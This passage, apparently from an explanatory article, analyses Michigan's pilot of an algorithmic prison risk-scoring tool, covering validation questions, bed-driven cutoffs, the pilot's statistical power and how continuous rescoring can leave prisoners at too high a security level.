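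A supervisor should therefore ask which measure the state used, what counts as violence, and whether the tool was tested on people whose data were not used to build it. Cartwright lists other questions the announcement leaves open, including which facts the tool uses, whether staff can override it, and how the state will check for bias. A supervisor could also apply the reachable-score test by checking whether a man at the highest level can do enough there to earn a lower one. The department says its violence prevention program is available at every level, but Crampton complains that people at higher levels get fewer programs. If that is so and courses lower the score, people with high scores have less chance to lower them.

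The cutoffs may also depend on the number of beds. The state has announced 870 more high-security beds since January, and an agency with empty beds may be tempted to find people to fill them.

The pilot could show whether assaults fall, but only if it includes a fairly large number of prisons. A prison with 1,200 men would have about 33 assaults a year at the state's average rate. If the new system cut that to 23, chance could easily explain the difference from a similar prison that kept the old system. With ten prisons using each system, a 30% fall would very likely be detectable. The Michigan Department of Corrections promises in *MDOC launches Safe Prisons Initiative* (2026) to keep evaluating its own work, so it could choose the comparison prisons now and publish the results whichever way they turn out.

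### Setbacks show up faster than reform

Continuous updating is likely to record trouble sooner than progress. A misconduct report can raise a man's score the evening of a fight, while a record of staying out of fights takes months to build. Some of this difference is reasonable, since one fight is much stronger evidence than one quiet day. A well-calibrated score should jump after a fight and then fall gradually if he stays out of others.

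If an agency moves people up as soon as they get a high score but moves them down only at an annual review, scoring them more often can leave more of them at too high a level, even if each score is more accurate than before. Suppose a man belongs below the cutoff, but data errors put him above it in 5% of assessments. If the errors are independent, his chance of at least one wrong high score in a year is about 10% when staff score him twice and 46% when they score him every month.

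Closer watching makes this worse, because the extra minor violations it turns up then support keeping a man at the higher level.

An agency can require two high scores in a row before moving up anyone who has not been violent, though this will sometimes delay a justified move. It can also use scores to prompt moves down as well as up, so that a man whose score has stayed low for three months automatically gets a review. Cartwright reports that Recidiviz's wider set of tools can already identify people eligible for reclassification or release. Michigan could publish the average number of days it takes to move people up after their scores rise and down after their scores fall.
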